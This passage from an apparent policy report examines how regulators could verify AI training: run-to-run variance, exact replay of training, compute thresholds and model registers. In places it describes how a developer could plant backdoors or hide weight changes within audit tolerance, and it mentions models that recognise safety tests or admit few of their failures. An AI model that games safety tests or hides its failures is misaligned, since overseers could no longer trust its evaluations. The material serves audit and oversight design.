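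The regulator could instead check the chosen model with a new test that the developer has never seen. If the new test also has a 10% error rate and the developer gets only one attempt, the chance that a bad model gets through falls from 52% to about 5%. The regulator doesn't need to know how many models the developer discarded. But the two tests must fail for different reasons. If a bad model passes the first test because it recognises safety tests, it may well pass the new one too.

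Selecting the model with the best score also inflates that score. Suppose the true scores of seven models have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the test adds noise with a standard deviation of 3 points. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of 5, and the best of the seven scores about 6.8 points above the mean on average. About 4.3 of those points reflect a better model, and the rest are luck on the test. The developer was still right to pick that model, because on average it is better than a typical model from the procedure.

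For example, in a competition entry described in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), the model's error score fell from 0.049 to 0.035 as the number of training examples rose from 2,000 to 2,600, with a single seed. The team submitted the model trained on 2,600 examples and later repeated the training with three new seeds at each of four data sizes. The submitted model was the best of all 16, and new runs of the same recipe averaged 0.041. The apparent benefit of more data also disappeared. One step of the original improvement had been statistically significant, but that calculation allowed for chance in the choice of test questions and not for chance in training.

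Picking the best run is legitimate when the developer's claim is about the chosen model and a fresh test supports it. The competition team could fairly submit its best model because the contest judged the model rather than the procedure that produced it. A developer that claims its procedure is safe has to count all the runs, since the next run is more likely to resemble the average than the best. Selecting for one property also does little to control another, so a developer that picks the run with the best coding score leaves the model's honesty to chance unless the two are related.

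## Whether a regulator can check that a procedure was followed

Suppose a law requires an extra stage of safety training, and a developer reports that it carried out the stage. The regulator receives the finished weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody can read. Testing the model's behaviour won't show whether the developer carried out the stage, because a developer that skipped it can blame a poor result on an unlucky run. Unless the regulator can check the training itself, it has to rely on the developer's report.

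Publishing the full training procedure doesn't by itself let a regulator check that it was followed. Hatta points out that even if a developer releases all 17 components in the top tier of the Linux Foundation's openness standard, someone who rebuilds the model from them may get different weights. A mismatch therefore doesn't prove that the developer misreported the procedure, because an honest developer's model could fail to match too.

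### Why the same recipe gives different weights

Rounding makes a long sum depend on the order of the additions, and different chips add in different orders. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, list several other ways in which two machines can disagree. Many chips can compute a × b + c in one instruction, which rounds once, or in two, which round after the multiplication and again after the addition. On a machine that kept only three digits, 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 would give

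1.0201 − 1.02 = 0.0001 with one rounding, and

1.02 − 1.02 = 0 with two.

The compiler, which translates the developer's code into instructions for the chip, often makes this choice without reporting it. Apple's graphics chips replace extremely small numbers with zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. The same seed also produces different random numbers on an NVIDIA chip, an Apple chip and an ordinary processor, because each has its own generator.

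Results can vary even on one machine if the chip's cores add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. *DASH* (2026) measured differences of around 0.0001 in the gradient between identical training passes when the software let the order vary, and none when it fixed the order. Without such additions, a machine usually repeats its results exactly. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that two standard programs for running trained models gave repeatable results on NVIDIA chips without special settings.

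Moving to another machine is harder, partly because chip makers don't publish all their software. NVIDIA's standard library for multiplying matrices, cuBLAS, picks a method according to the size of the problem, and users can't see how it decides (Yang, Deng and colleagues, *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, 2026). *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) ran seven matrix multiplications with the same inputs on three models of NVIDIA chip. With cuBLAS, none of the seven results were identical on all three chips. Where two chips' results differed, at least 88% of the output numbers were different, though by no more than about five millionths of the output's scale.

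Such tiny differences grow during training. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) repeated a published pre-training run of a model with 150 million weights, using the original settings and seed. The new model started from the same weights as the original, then drifted away. At a later step, the two were 1.15 apart on the paper's measure of distance, while the new model was 1.41 from published models with other seeds. An honest team that followed the recipe closely therefore got a model only slightly nearer to the original than models trained with different seeds were.

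### Checks that accept a near match

Because honest repeats of a training run didn't match exactly, researchers first proposed checks that accept a near match. In proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals and records which data it used in between. A verifier picks some intervals, typically those in which the weights changed most, and repeats the training from one saved point to the next. It accepts the record if the resulting weights are within a set distance of the developer's. Faking a consistent series of intermediate weights is supposed to take at least as much computation as real training.

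Proof-of-training-data, from Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, checks which data a model was trained on. A model tends to predict a text unusually well soon after training on it. The verifier can therefore test each saved version of the model on the data that the developer says it had just been trained on. If the developer used other data, the model will predict the declared data less well than expected.

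When a verifier compares weights, its tolerance has to be large enough to allow for rounding differences, so a dishonest developer can hide changes smaller than that. Suppose rounding can make a repeat of one interval differ from the recorded weights by up to a distance δ, and the verifier therefore accepts anything within δ. If rounding errors point in random directions, they add up to about √m × δ over m intervals. A developer that pushes the weights by almost δ in the same direction every time moves them by about m × δ. Over 800 intervals, rounding moves the weights by about 28δ and the developer moves them by about 800δ, yet every interval passes. Errors in real training don't add up so neatly, but the verifier still can't tell a small deliberate push from rounding.

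Donaghy and colleagues argue that both methods could miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen phrase triggers, because a dishonest developer may need only a few training examples to plant one.

Even accidental damage can be almost invisible at first. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a run at ByteDance that used about a thousand chips. A bug corrupted a few rows of the table that the model uses to represent words. The loss first differed from that of a correct run by 0.00001. Experts searched for five days without finding the cause. The researchers warn that a looser tolerance gives fewer false alarms but hides small, systematic errors like this one.

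### Replaying Open-1B one step at a time

A regulator needs no tolerance to check the training of Open-1B, a language model from the company Gensyn, because the engineers wrote every operation to return the same bits on NVIDIA chips, Apple chips and ordinary processors. Gensyn released the model in September 2026. It has 1.6 billion weights, and Gensyn pre-trained it on 400 billion tokens using 48 NVIDIA H100 chips.

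They fixed the order of additions in every sum, including the sums that combine results from different chips. They always round a × b + c twice, once after the multiplication and once after the addition. They set very small numbers to zero on every machine because Apple's chips already do so. Each random number depends only on the seed and its position in the sequence, so any chip can compute the millionth one directly, however many chips share the work.

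The data order also had to stay the same on any number of chips. Gensyn defined one long list of text passages, W0, W1, W2 and so on, which depends only on the seed and the dataset. The software then divides the list among R chips, numbered 0 to R − 1. Each chip takes the passages whose position, divided by R, leaves a remainder equal to the chip's number. An auditor with a single chip takes all the passages in the same order.

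Gensyn published the data, the training code, the saved state of the run every 100 steps and a hash for each step. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing one bit of the file gives a different hash. To check a step, an auditor loads the last state saved before it and reruns the training from there, with one chip doing the work of all 48 in turn. The program adds up the gradients in the order the cluster used, updates the weights and computes the hash. If this matches the published hash, the step happened as declared.

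No single auditor is likely to check the whole run. At the speeds Donaghy and colleagues report, one H100 would need about 15 minutes to check a typical step and almost two and a half years to check all 80,957 steps. They therefore want many independent auditors to check a few steps each.

Although the check is exact, it gives full assurance only if auditors cover every step. If 1% of the steps are false, checking 299 random steps gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. But if only one step is false, checking 1,000 random steps gives about a 1% chance of finding it. One step might be enough to plant a backdoor, since a typical step in this run processes 1,152 passages of about 4,000 tokens each.

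This kind of training is slow. Ordinary software trained the same design 6.8 times faster on one eight-chip machine and 5.2 times faster on six machines. Hashing added about six seconds to each step. Gensyn saved time by doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit whole numbers, and its model finished with a loss about 0.2 higher than a comparison model that used a standard 16-bit format. With a fivefold slowdown, a frontier training run that now costs $490 million would cost about $2.5 billion.

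A regulator would also want more evidence before relying on the method. Gensyn describes its library of operations as proprietary, so the regulator would have to examine the library or write its own. Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *CertiSum* that Gensyn has not reported a replay on a different number of chips, although it designed the system to allow one.

### Getting the same bits more cheaply

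Large developers already want repeatable training, mainly because it helps them find bugs. In *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek-AI (2026) reports making the arithmetic repeatable from end to end for a family of models, the largest with 1.6 trillion weights. It replaced the cuBLAS maths library with its own. It also gave each core a separate total and combined these in a fixed order, where cores had previously added to a shared total in the order they finished. DeepSeek-AI says this came with "minimal performance overhead" and lists the benefits as debugging, the study of unstable training and consistent post-training. It does not list outside audits, but they would need the same kind of arithmetic.

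NVIDIA has done similar work on Megatron Core, its software for large training runs. According to a comparison by Rhyner and colleagues, NVIDIA reported in October 2026 that making pre-training exactly repeatable reduces its speed by about 2%. However, the run repeats exactly only if the developer keeps the same arrangement of chips. PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building models, also has a deterministic mode, but Yang and colleagues note that its guarantee covers only one release on one platform.

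Repeatability on the same machines is enough for a developer looking for a bug. It is less useful to a regulator, who could replay the run only on the developer's own cluster and would have to trust that cluster. The check might also become impossible once the developer replaced its chips.

Rhyner and colleagues obtained identical results on different makers' chips with much less overhead than Gensyn. They train in MXFP4, a format that stores each number in four bits and gives each block of 32 numbers a shared scale. The numbers are so coarse that a chip can often add up their products without rounding, and an exact sum is the same whatever the order of addition. Their system, CertiSum, identifies the sums that are certain to be exact and recomputes the others exactly. AMD and NVIDIA chips produced identical weights over 200 training steps on a model with 8 billion weights. With the makers'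 ordinary software, the losses on the two chips typically differed by about 1%, and at one step by 20%.

| System | Same chips and layout | Different number of chips | Different makers' chips | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Megatron Core | Identical | No guarantee | No guarantee | About 2% slower |
| CertiSum | Identical | Identical | Identical | 12–60% slower with larger inputs |
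| Open-1B | Identical | Designed to be identical | Identical | 5.2–6.8 times slower |

On a $490 million run, CertiSum's slowdown would add between roughly $60 million and $300 million. This is still a lot to pay for an audit, but far less than Gensyn's method would add. There is also much less evidence for CertiSum, which was tested for only 200 steps, compared with Open-1B's 80,957.

Zhou and colleagues, who built OpGuard for ByteDance, consider complete repeatability too expensive for production runs, if it is feasible at all. OpGuard instead records a short fingerprint of the numbers at certain points in each training step, then finds the first point where two runs differ. ByteDance diagnosed 20 bugs with it in eight months of use. Developers that already keep fingerprints like these could give them to a regulator at little extra cost.

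Auditors could also do the slow work themselves. Yang and colleagues reverse-engineered the hidden arithmetic of cuBLAS, and their version matched it bit for bit on three recent NVIDIA chips, apart from one bug in the library. *Hawkeye* (2026) presents a system that exactly reproduces a graphics chip's matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor. If such tools eventually cover whole training runs, a developer could train at nearly full speed and auditors could reproduce its chips' calculations afterward. So far the tools cover only matrix multiplications, and an auditor would also need to reproduce everything else in a training step.

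### Reinforcement learning and live tools

The Open-1B audit covers only pre-training. A replay of reinforcement learning also has to reproduce every answer the model sampled and learned from. Developers usually have one program generate the answers and another update the weights. The two programs divide the work among chips differently, so they give slightly different probabilities for the same token.

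This mismatch can ruin the training itself, which gives developers a commercial reason to fix it. In *Different Parallelism, Same Bits*, Zhu, Xin and colleagues (2026) used unmodified software to train a model with 30 billion weights, and its score on a mathematics competition fell from 34% to 2% by step 300. When they made the two programs' results match bit for bit, the model improved throughout training. Earlier methods forced both programs to add in the same order, which could reduce training speed by up to 91%. Zhu and colleagues avoided nearly all of this slowdown, partly by using whole numbers to combine results from different chips, since whole-number addition gives the same total in any order.

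Some teams have repeated complete reinforcement learning runs. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports two runs on a model with 8 billion weights that produced identical training curves, though answer generation was about 34% slower. vLLM's *Reproducibility* gives settings for bit-for-bit repeats and an example using a model with half a billion weights. These demonstrations are useful, but the models are small, and frontier developers also train theirs to use tools.

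During such training, a model may search the web, run programs or ask another model for help, and the same search can return different pages the next day. The developer can record every response and reuse it in the replay. An auditor can then confirm that the weights follow from the recorded responses, but not that the tools gave those responses. If the developer put a false web page into the record and trained on it, the replay would still match. The auditor would need other evidence for a sample of the responses, such as the search provider's logs.

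### What a matching hash proves

A complete replay establishes whether the declared procedure produced the model's weights, which is what a regulator must check under a process rule. If a law banned training on instructions for growing pathogens, for example, auditors could search the declared data for such instructions, and the replay would confirm that the model had learned from nothing else.

Donaghy and colleagues go too far when they say that an auditor can be certain which biases may be present in the model. Open-1B's dataset contains 332 million documents, and nobody knows how to predict a model's behaviour by reading its training data. If nobody notices a poisoned document in the declared data that gives the model a backdoor, the replay will still match perfectly.

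Replay also gives no evidence about how a rerun would turn out. Fixing the seed can make a bad outcome repeatable. If a regulator had approved the seed and exact settings that produced the worst of Feng and colleagues' 20 models, every replay would have produced that same model.

A developer that chooses its own seed could train with ten seeds in private and declare only the run that did best on the regulator's tests. That run would still replay correctly. To prevent this, the developer could file hashes of its code and data before the regulator draws the seed at random. A developer that disliked the result would then have to ask for another seed, which would leave a record. The filing would have to cover details as small as how the software splits each batch, because these affect rounding, and the developer could otherwise vary them until it got a result it liked.

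### Secrets, storage and undeclared runs

To replay a run, an auditor needs the code, data and saved states, which are among a frontier developer's most valuable secrets. The developer may also have no legal right to share the data. Hatta notes that training data can contain personal information or copyrighted work, and that some laws allow developers to collect text for analysis but not to pass it on. Inspectors could avoid both problems by replaying the run on their own chips in the developer's building. That would work only if their chips could reproduce the developer's arithmetic, so getting the same results on different hardware matters for confidentiality as well as independence.

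Saved states take up a lot of space. Each one from the Open-1B run holds the weights and two running averages needed for the next update, which total about 16 gigabytes. The 810 or so states fill about 13 terabytes. A model with a thousand times as many weights, saved equally often and in the same way, would need about 13,000 terabytes. A developer could save less often, but each spot check would take longer.

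Replaying the whole run costs at least as much as the original if the auditor's hardware is no more efficient. Spot checks are much cheaper. If a $490 million run consisted of 10,000 equal stretches, replaying 299 of them would cost about $15 million. The regulator should choose the stretches only after the developer has filed its hashes. Otherwise, the developer could follow the procedure only in the stretches it knew would be checked.

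A replay can't reveal a run that nobody declared. A developer might submit one model for audit and sell another, but the regulator can catch this by comparing the hash of the audited weights with the hash of the weights in use. An undeclared model that generates training text for the declared one is harder to detect. The declared run would still replay exactly, with the generated text listed in its data. To find the hidden model, the regulator would need other evidence, such as compute use that the declared runs don't account for.

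### Inspecting records and questioning staff

Some required steps leave no trace in the weights. If a law requires a person to approve each stage of training, or requires the developer to pause and study test results, the arithmetic can be identical whether or not anyone does so. Replay therefore does not help inspectors check the duty of human oversight in the SAFE AI Act draft. They would have to look at records and talk to the people involved.

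Regulators could visit the developer, as FDA inspectors visited the makers of intravenous fluids. They could compare the list of jobs that ran on the cluster with the runs the developer declared, and read the history of changes to the training code. They could also ask engineers separately why the company abandoned a run. Staff may know things that no file contains, such as an instruction to leave a bad result out of a report. Such inspections work with the software developers use today and would probably cost far less than replaying a large run.

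The weakness of checking training records is that the developer writes them. If a developer had to file a hash of its logs every day, it couldn't change earlier entries without being detected, but it could still make false entries on the day. A regulator could rerun a few stretches of training, without advance notice, to check whether the logged training produced the saved weights. The developer would have to keep its saved states and exact settings for this, and investigators would need the same material if the model later caused harm.

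## What to count and register when one procedure gives different models

Feng and colleagues trained 20 small models with roughly the same amount of compute each, but the share of failures that a model admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. Compute is easy to regulate because an unlucky run doesn't change it, but for the same reason regulators can't use it to tell whether a run went well.

Lawmakers mostly use compute to decide which models the rest of a law applies to. They can do this without knowing how any run turned out, but they need rules about what to count, including whether to count runs that the developer discarded. A similar question for registers of models is whether two models from one procedure should share an entry or have one each.

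### Estimating training compute

In a dense language model, every weight takes part in processing every token. The usual estimate of the compute needed to train one is

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens and C is in FLOP. For each token, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction. Working out the gradient takes about twice as many operations, which brings the total to six.

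A model with 100 billion weights and 16 trillion training tokens would need about

6 × 10^11 × 1.6 × 10^13 = 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

This is just under 10^25, an important threshold in EU law, and another trillion tokens would take it to 1.02 × 10^25. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept any estimate that the developer judges accurate to within 30%. The true figure could therefore be as high as 1.25 × 10^25 even if the developer has honestly reported a number below the threshold.

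The procedure fixes P and D, so the formula gives the same result for every rerun. The actual compute can differ slightly between runs that use reinforcement learning, because some models write longer answers than others. But developers report compute to the Commission with only two significant figures, so a difference that small would often not show.

Developers can also work from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, training took 370,000 chip-hours on chips with a top speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, the total is

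370,000 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

### Thresholds in Europe and the United States

EU law uses two thresholds. Above 10^23 FLOP, the Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave this figure in July. A small model can exceed the threshold by training on more data. In the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion weights used 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP and falls below the threshold, while one with 600 million weights used 1.3 × 10^23 and exceeds it, because it trained on about 11 times as many tokens. The Commission also allows exceptions, such as a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that generates text but can only transcribe speech.

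The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among the most capable and poses systemic risk, so its developer must assess and reduce that risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. Under the guidelines, developers are expected to estimate training compute before the main pre-training run begins, so notification can come before there is a model to test. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

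California's SB 53 applies above 10^26 FLOP of training compute. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). New York has no threshold in force yet, because its RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

### Seven principles for counting

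A threshold gives developers a reason to report low numbers. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles that would make these numbers harder to manipulate without discouraging safety work.

Casper and colleagues' broadest principle is to count all the compute and technical costs of a project. If the law counted only the final training run, a developer could move work into other stages, such as training a larger model to teach the final one. They give the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose maker reported direct development costs of less than $6 million. According to Casper and colleagues, that figure left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a more powerful model that DeepSeek-V3 had learned from. They would also count discarded branches, because developers often train several models and keep the best.

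Another principle exempts open models and datasets that a developer gets free from others, because their compute is often impossible to trace and everyone else can use them too. This exemption would create a loophole, since a developer could publish a half-trained model and count only the rest of the training. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators still count the compute used for anything the same developer released recently, for example in the previous six months.

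Developers could also exempt work they do only to reduce risks to society, such as removing child abuse material from training data. Otherwise, a developer close to the threshold could avoid regulation by doing less safety work. Some might describe ordinary improvements as safety work, so developers would have to justify each exemption in a form that auditors can check.

Developers can't always measure everything, for example the compute behind answers they buy from another company's model. Casper and colleagues would let them use reasonable estimates, and would often expect them to, so that missing data is no excuse for leaving something out. Developers would have to explain every estimate and exemption in an itemised report, which makes it harder to hide a doubtful one inside a total.

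They also want separate thresholds for cost and compute, with either one enough to trigger the law. Data written by people costs a lot but takes no compute, while data generated by a model is cheap but takes a lot of compute, so a developer could stay below a single threshold by switching from one kind to the other. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made avoiding the law easier. According to a California Assembly analysis, its main test covered a model only if training both used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, so staying below either figure would have been enough.

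The last principle is to update the thresholds and accounting standards regularly, perhaps every three or six months. Developers keep getting more capability from the same compute, so increasingly capable models will fall below a fixed threshold.

### What industry and current rules leave out

The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, recommends a narrower count. It leaves out discarded versions and branches, on the grounds that the final model doesn't explicitly contain information from them. It also leaves out calculations that a chip repeats only to save memory. Casper and colleagues object that rules like these would let developers omit substantial parts of their work.

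The Forum also proposes that if several variants of one pre-trained model exceed the threshold, the developer would report only the best one in each period of, say, six months. It argues that assessing every variant would be extremely expensive and reveal little more. This argument is reasonable for capability, because the most capable variant sets the upper limit, but it is much weaker for behaviour that varies between reruns. If a developer has seven variants and their test scores are unrelated to their honesty, the variant with the best score has only a one-in-seven chance of being the least honest. If it isn't, the regulator would get no report on the least honest variant unless the developer volunteered one, which the proposal allows.

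An Epoch AI essay, written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, explains that current counts leave out some important uses of compute. When legislators drafted the EU's AI Act, pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute, so total compute was a fairly good guide to capability. Developers have since found that a little extra training in reasoning can make a model much more capable. OpenAI's o1-high scored 77% on a difficult science test, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. Epoch AI's best guess is that o1-high started from GPT-4o and that the extra training used less than 10% as much compute as pre-training.

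Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger "teacher" model, distorts the count even more. A model with 8 billion weights that trains on 15 trillion tokens uses 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about one-fourteenth of the EU's upper threshold. Its teacher may have used 10^26 FLOP, but the Commission's guidelines don't require the developer to include the teacher's training. They also exclude the compute for training reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. Giving a finished model a web browser or coding tools can also greatly increase what it can do without using any training compute.

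### Whether discarded reruns should count

If discarded reruns count, a developer that repeats training to find out how reliable its procedure is can face more regulation than one that trains the same model once. Suppose a training run takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer that trains once stays well below California's threshold. If it trains five times and the law counts every run, the total is 1.5 × 10^26 and the law applies.

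This effect is limited to developers near the threshold. For a company that does five runs, the rule changes the outcome only if each run takes between 2 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. A company whose single run already exceeds 10^26 FLOP gains nothing by avoiding reruns, so the rule would mostly not affect the companies with the most powerful models.

Leaving reruns out also has a drawback, because a developer that trains ten models and releases the most capable will tend to have a better model than its compute figure suggests. Choosing among the ten improves the released model, even though it contains no weights from the other nine.

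Neither of the laws in force clearly settles whether reruns count. As Orrick summarises it, California's count covers the original run and whatever the developer later did to that model, which seems to exclude discarded reruns. The Commission's guidelines don't mention reruns, and their examples support different answers. A developer can leave out purely diagnostic work, and research that improves the model only through what people learn from it. A rerun that only measures variation would fit either description. But if a developer generates 100 pieces of training text and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100, because it needed them all to find those ten. By the same reasoning, a developer that trains ten models and releases the best would have to count the compute for all ten.

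The principles from Casper and colleagues would exempt reruns from the threshold if they serve only to reduce risk. Reruns that check how often a procedure produces a deceptive model could qualify, but not once the developer also uses them to choose a more capable product. An auditor might struggle to tell which purpose the developer had, especially if the developer decided how to use the reruns after seeing the results. But the itemised report would still list the reruns, whether or not they count towards the threshold.

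### Compute as a trigger for scrutiny

Heim and Koessler (2024) make the best-known case for compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They argue that training compute correlates with capabilities and risks, and that regulators can measure it early and outsiders can verify it. They conclude that it was the most suitable first filter available. A model above the threshold would need notification, testing and a risk assessment, and the results would help determine the developer's obligations. Heim and Koessler say that compute alone should not determine those obligations.

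Run-to-run variation does little to weaken this argument. A good run and a bad run both cross the threshold, so both models get tested, and the tests can detect the difference. A cap on inputs of the kind the draft SAFE AI Act would allow relies much more heavily on compute, because models that stay below the cap don't then get tested.

The filter does fail when a dangerous ability appears in only some of the runs below the threshold. If 5% of such runs acquire the ability and developers complete 40 of them in a year, the chance that at least one does is

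1 − 0.95^40 ≈ 87%,

and the law would require nobody to examine that model. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these models but would also bring in many harmless ones.

The EU rules let a developer argue that a model above 10^25 FLOP isn't among the most capable. The developer may support this with forecasts of test scores, since training may not have finished. Those forecasts could be wrong for the actual run, particularly if an ability appears in only some runs. The Commission partly guards against this by requiring a new notification if the facts behind an accepted argument change substantially. It also refuses to exempt a model because of safeguards the developer has added or plans to add.

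Since 2024, compute has become a worse guide to capability, but regulators have not found a replacement. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission called compute "an imperfect proxy" but still chose it as the most suitable option. Epoch AI thinks compute can still identify which models deserve scrutiny, but warns that it will become less reliable for this purpose if the law counts a shrinking share of what makes models capable.

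Thresholds can also cover too many models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU's 10^25 threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, but it had not committed to doing so. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the Commission planned to prioritize reviewing the threshold that year, while work on other criteria for systemic risk had become a lower priority. If the Commission only raises the threshold, it will reduce its workload, but more distilled models will fall below it.

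California legislators removed models below the compute threshold from SB 53 before passing it, according to another California Assembly analysis. The law does require a yearly review of its definition of a frontier model. It also recommends that future safety laws not rely on compute alone, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

### Registering models

A register can give a government basic facts about who is building powerful models. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) proposed that developers confidentially disclose each large model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. The threshold for registration would be slightly above the capabilities of GPT-4, then the leading model. Developers would keep the weights and data files, and the register would set no safety standard. It would be illegal to deploy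 an unregistered model or use its services, so customers would have a reason to ask for proof of registration. They compare this with the registration of companies and of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens.

McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, worked out such a system in detail. A developer would have to register a model before releasing it to the public if it met any of several conditions:

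- it used at least 10^26 FLOP in training
- it trained on at least 10^14 tokens
- it used at least 10^12 weights at a time when running
- it used at least 10^23 FLOP and either trained mainly on data about a high-risk field, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or had shown that it made dangerous work in that field easier.

The entry would include the compute, the data, a general description of the design and the results of the developer's tests. Developers would confirm or update it twice a year.

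McKernon and colleagues considered registration earlier in development but rejected it for now because the information would be less reliable and developers train many models that they never release. Registering models later keeps the burden low, but discarded reruns would never reach the register.

The EU's current rules for general-purpose models require less than this in a developer's first notice to the Commission. For a model above 10^25 FLOP, the notice must give the compute figure and explain the estimate. The AI Office can also request the developer's technical documents on training, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A separate EU database covers AI systems for high-risk uses such as education and law enforcement, and mainly lists who is responsible for them.

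China's register, as McKernon and colleagues described it in 2024, covers algorithms that generate new content or could shape public opinion or mobilise people. The provider must report its name, the field of use and a self-assessment within ten days of publication. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to notify the government about models above 10^26 FLOP, but it is no longer in force.

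### Procedure, run, weights or family

Suppose a developer pre-trains one model and runs the same post-training procedure on it twice. The two models do equally well on standard tests, but the first reports 85% of its failures and the second only 30%. The developer releases the first, then a month later replaces it with the second without announcing the change. The information a regulator could get from a register would depend on what each entry identifies.

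| Each entry identifies | Entries for the two reruns | What the regulator could see | What the regulator would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training procedure | One | Changes to the data, code or settings | The replacement |
| Training run | Two, if registration comes before each run | That there was a second run, even if the developer discarded it | Which model people are using |
| Weights | Two, once both are released | The replacement | Any rerun the developer never released |
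| Model family | One, with two versions | Who is responsible for both models, and that a new version exists | The change in honesty, if a new version needs only a name |

A register of weights could identify each model by a hash, which would also let an auditor match the released model to an exact replay of its training. But every small correction to the weights would change the hash and require a new entry. A register of runs has a similar problem, because the developer could present the second run as just a branch of the first. None of the four options would reveal the drop in honesty unless the developer tested the second model and had to report the result.

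McKernon and colleagues recommend registering models in families, partly because so many models can share one name. GPT-3 began as eight models and had grown to at least 50 by the time they wrote. They note that the FDA lets a drug maker register different strengths of the same medicine together. Under their proposal, a new version needs a full entry if it exceeds the family's most capable members by about 20% in size, compute, training data or a dangerous capability, or if enough time has passed. Otherwise, the developer reports only its name. A rerun has the same size, compute and data as the original run, so it would normally need just a name. The comparison with medicines doesn't hold here, because a drug maker knows how two strengths differ, while an AI developer may not know how two reruns differ.

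Casper and colleagues also see a case for regulating developers or model families. They note that closely related models will often but not always behave alike, and that applying every requirement to each model may be impractical. They don't settle how a regulator should handle closely related models that behave differently.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a model begins with its main pre-training run and remains the same model whatever its developer later does to it. The two models in the example would therefore count as one. If the developer had repeated the pre-training as well, the second would apparently count as a new model and need its own notification, even if it behaved exactly like the first. The guidelines thus distinguish models by pre-training, which has traditionally used the most compute, but Feng and colleagues found wide differences in honesty after reinforcement learning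 alone.

The developer of a model with systemic risk still has to assess the risks throughout the model's life and before key decisions about it, so the developer could not lawfully ignore the replacement. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if its training uses more than a third of the original model's compute. Twenty companies could each run the same post-training on the same model and sell 20 products that differ as much as Feng and colleagues' models did, and none would have to notify the Commission.
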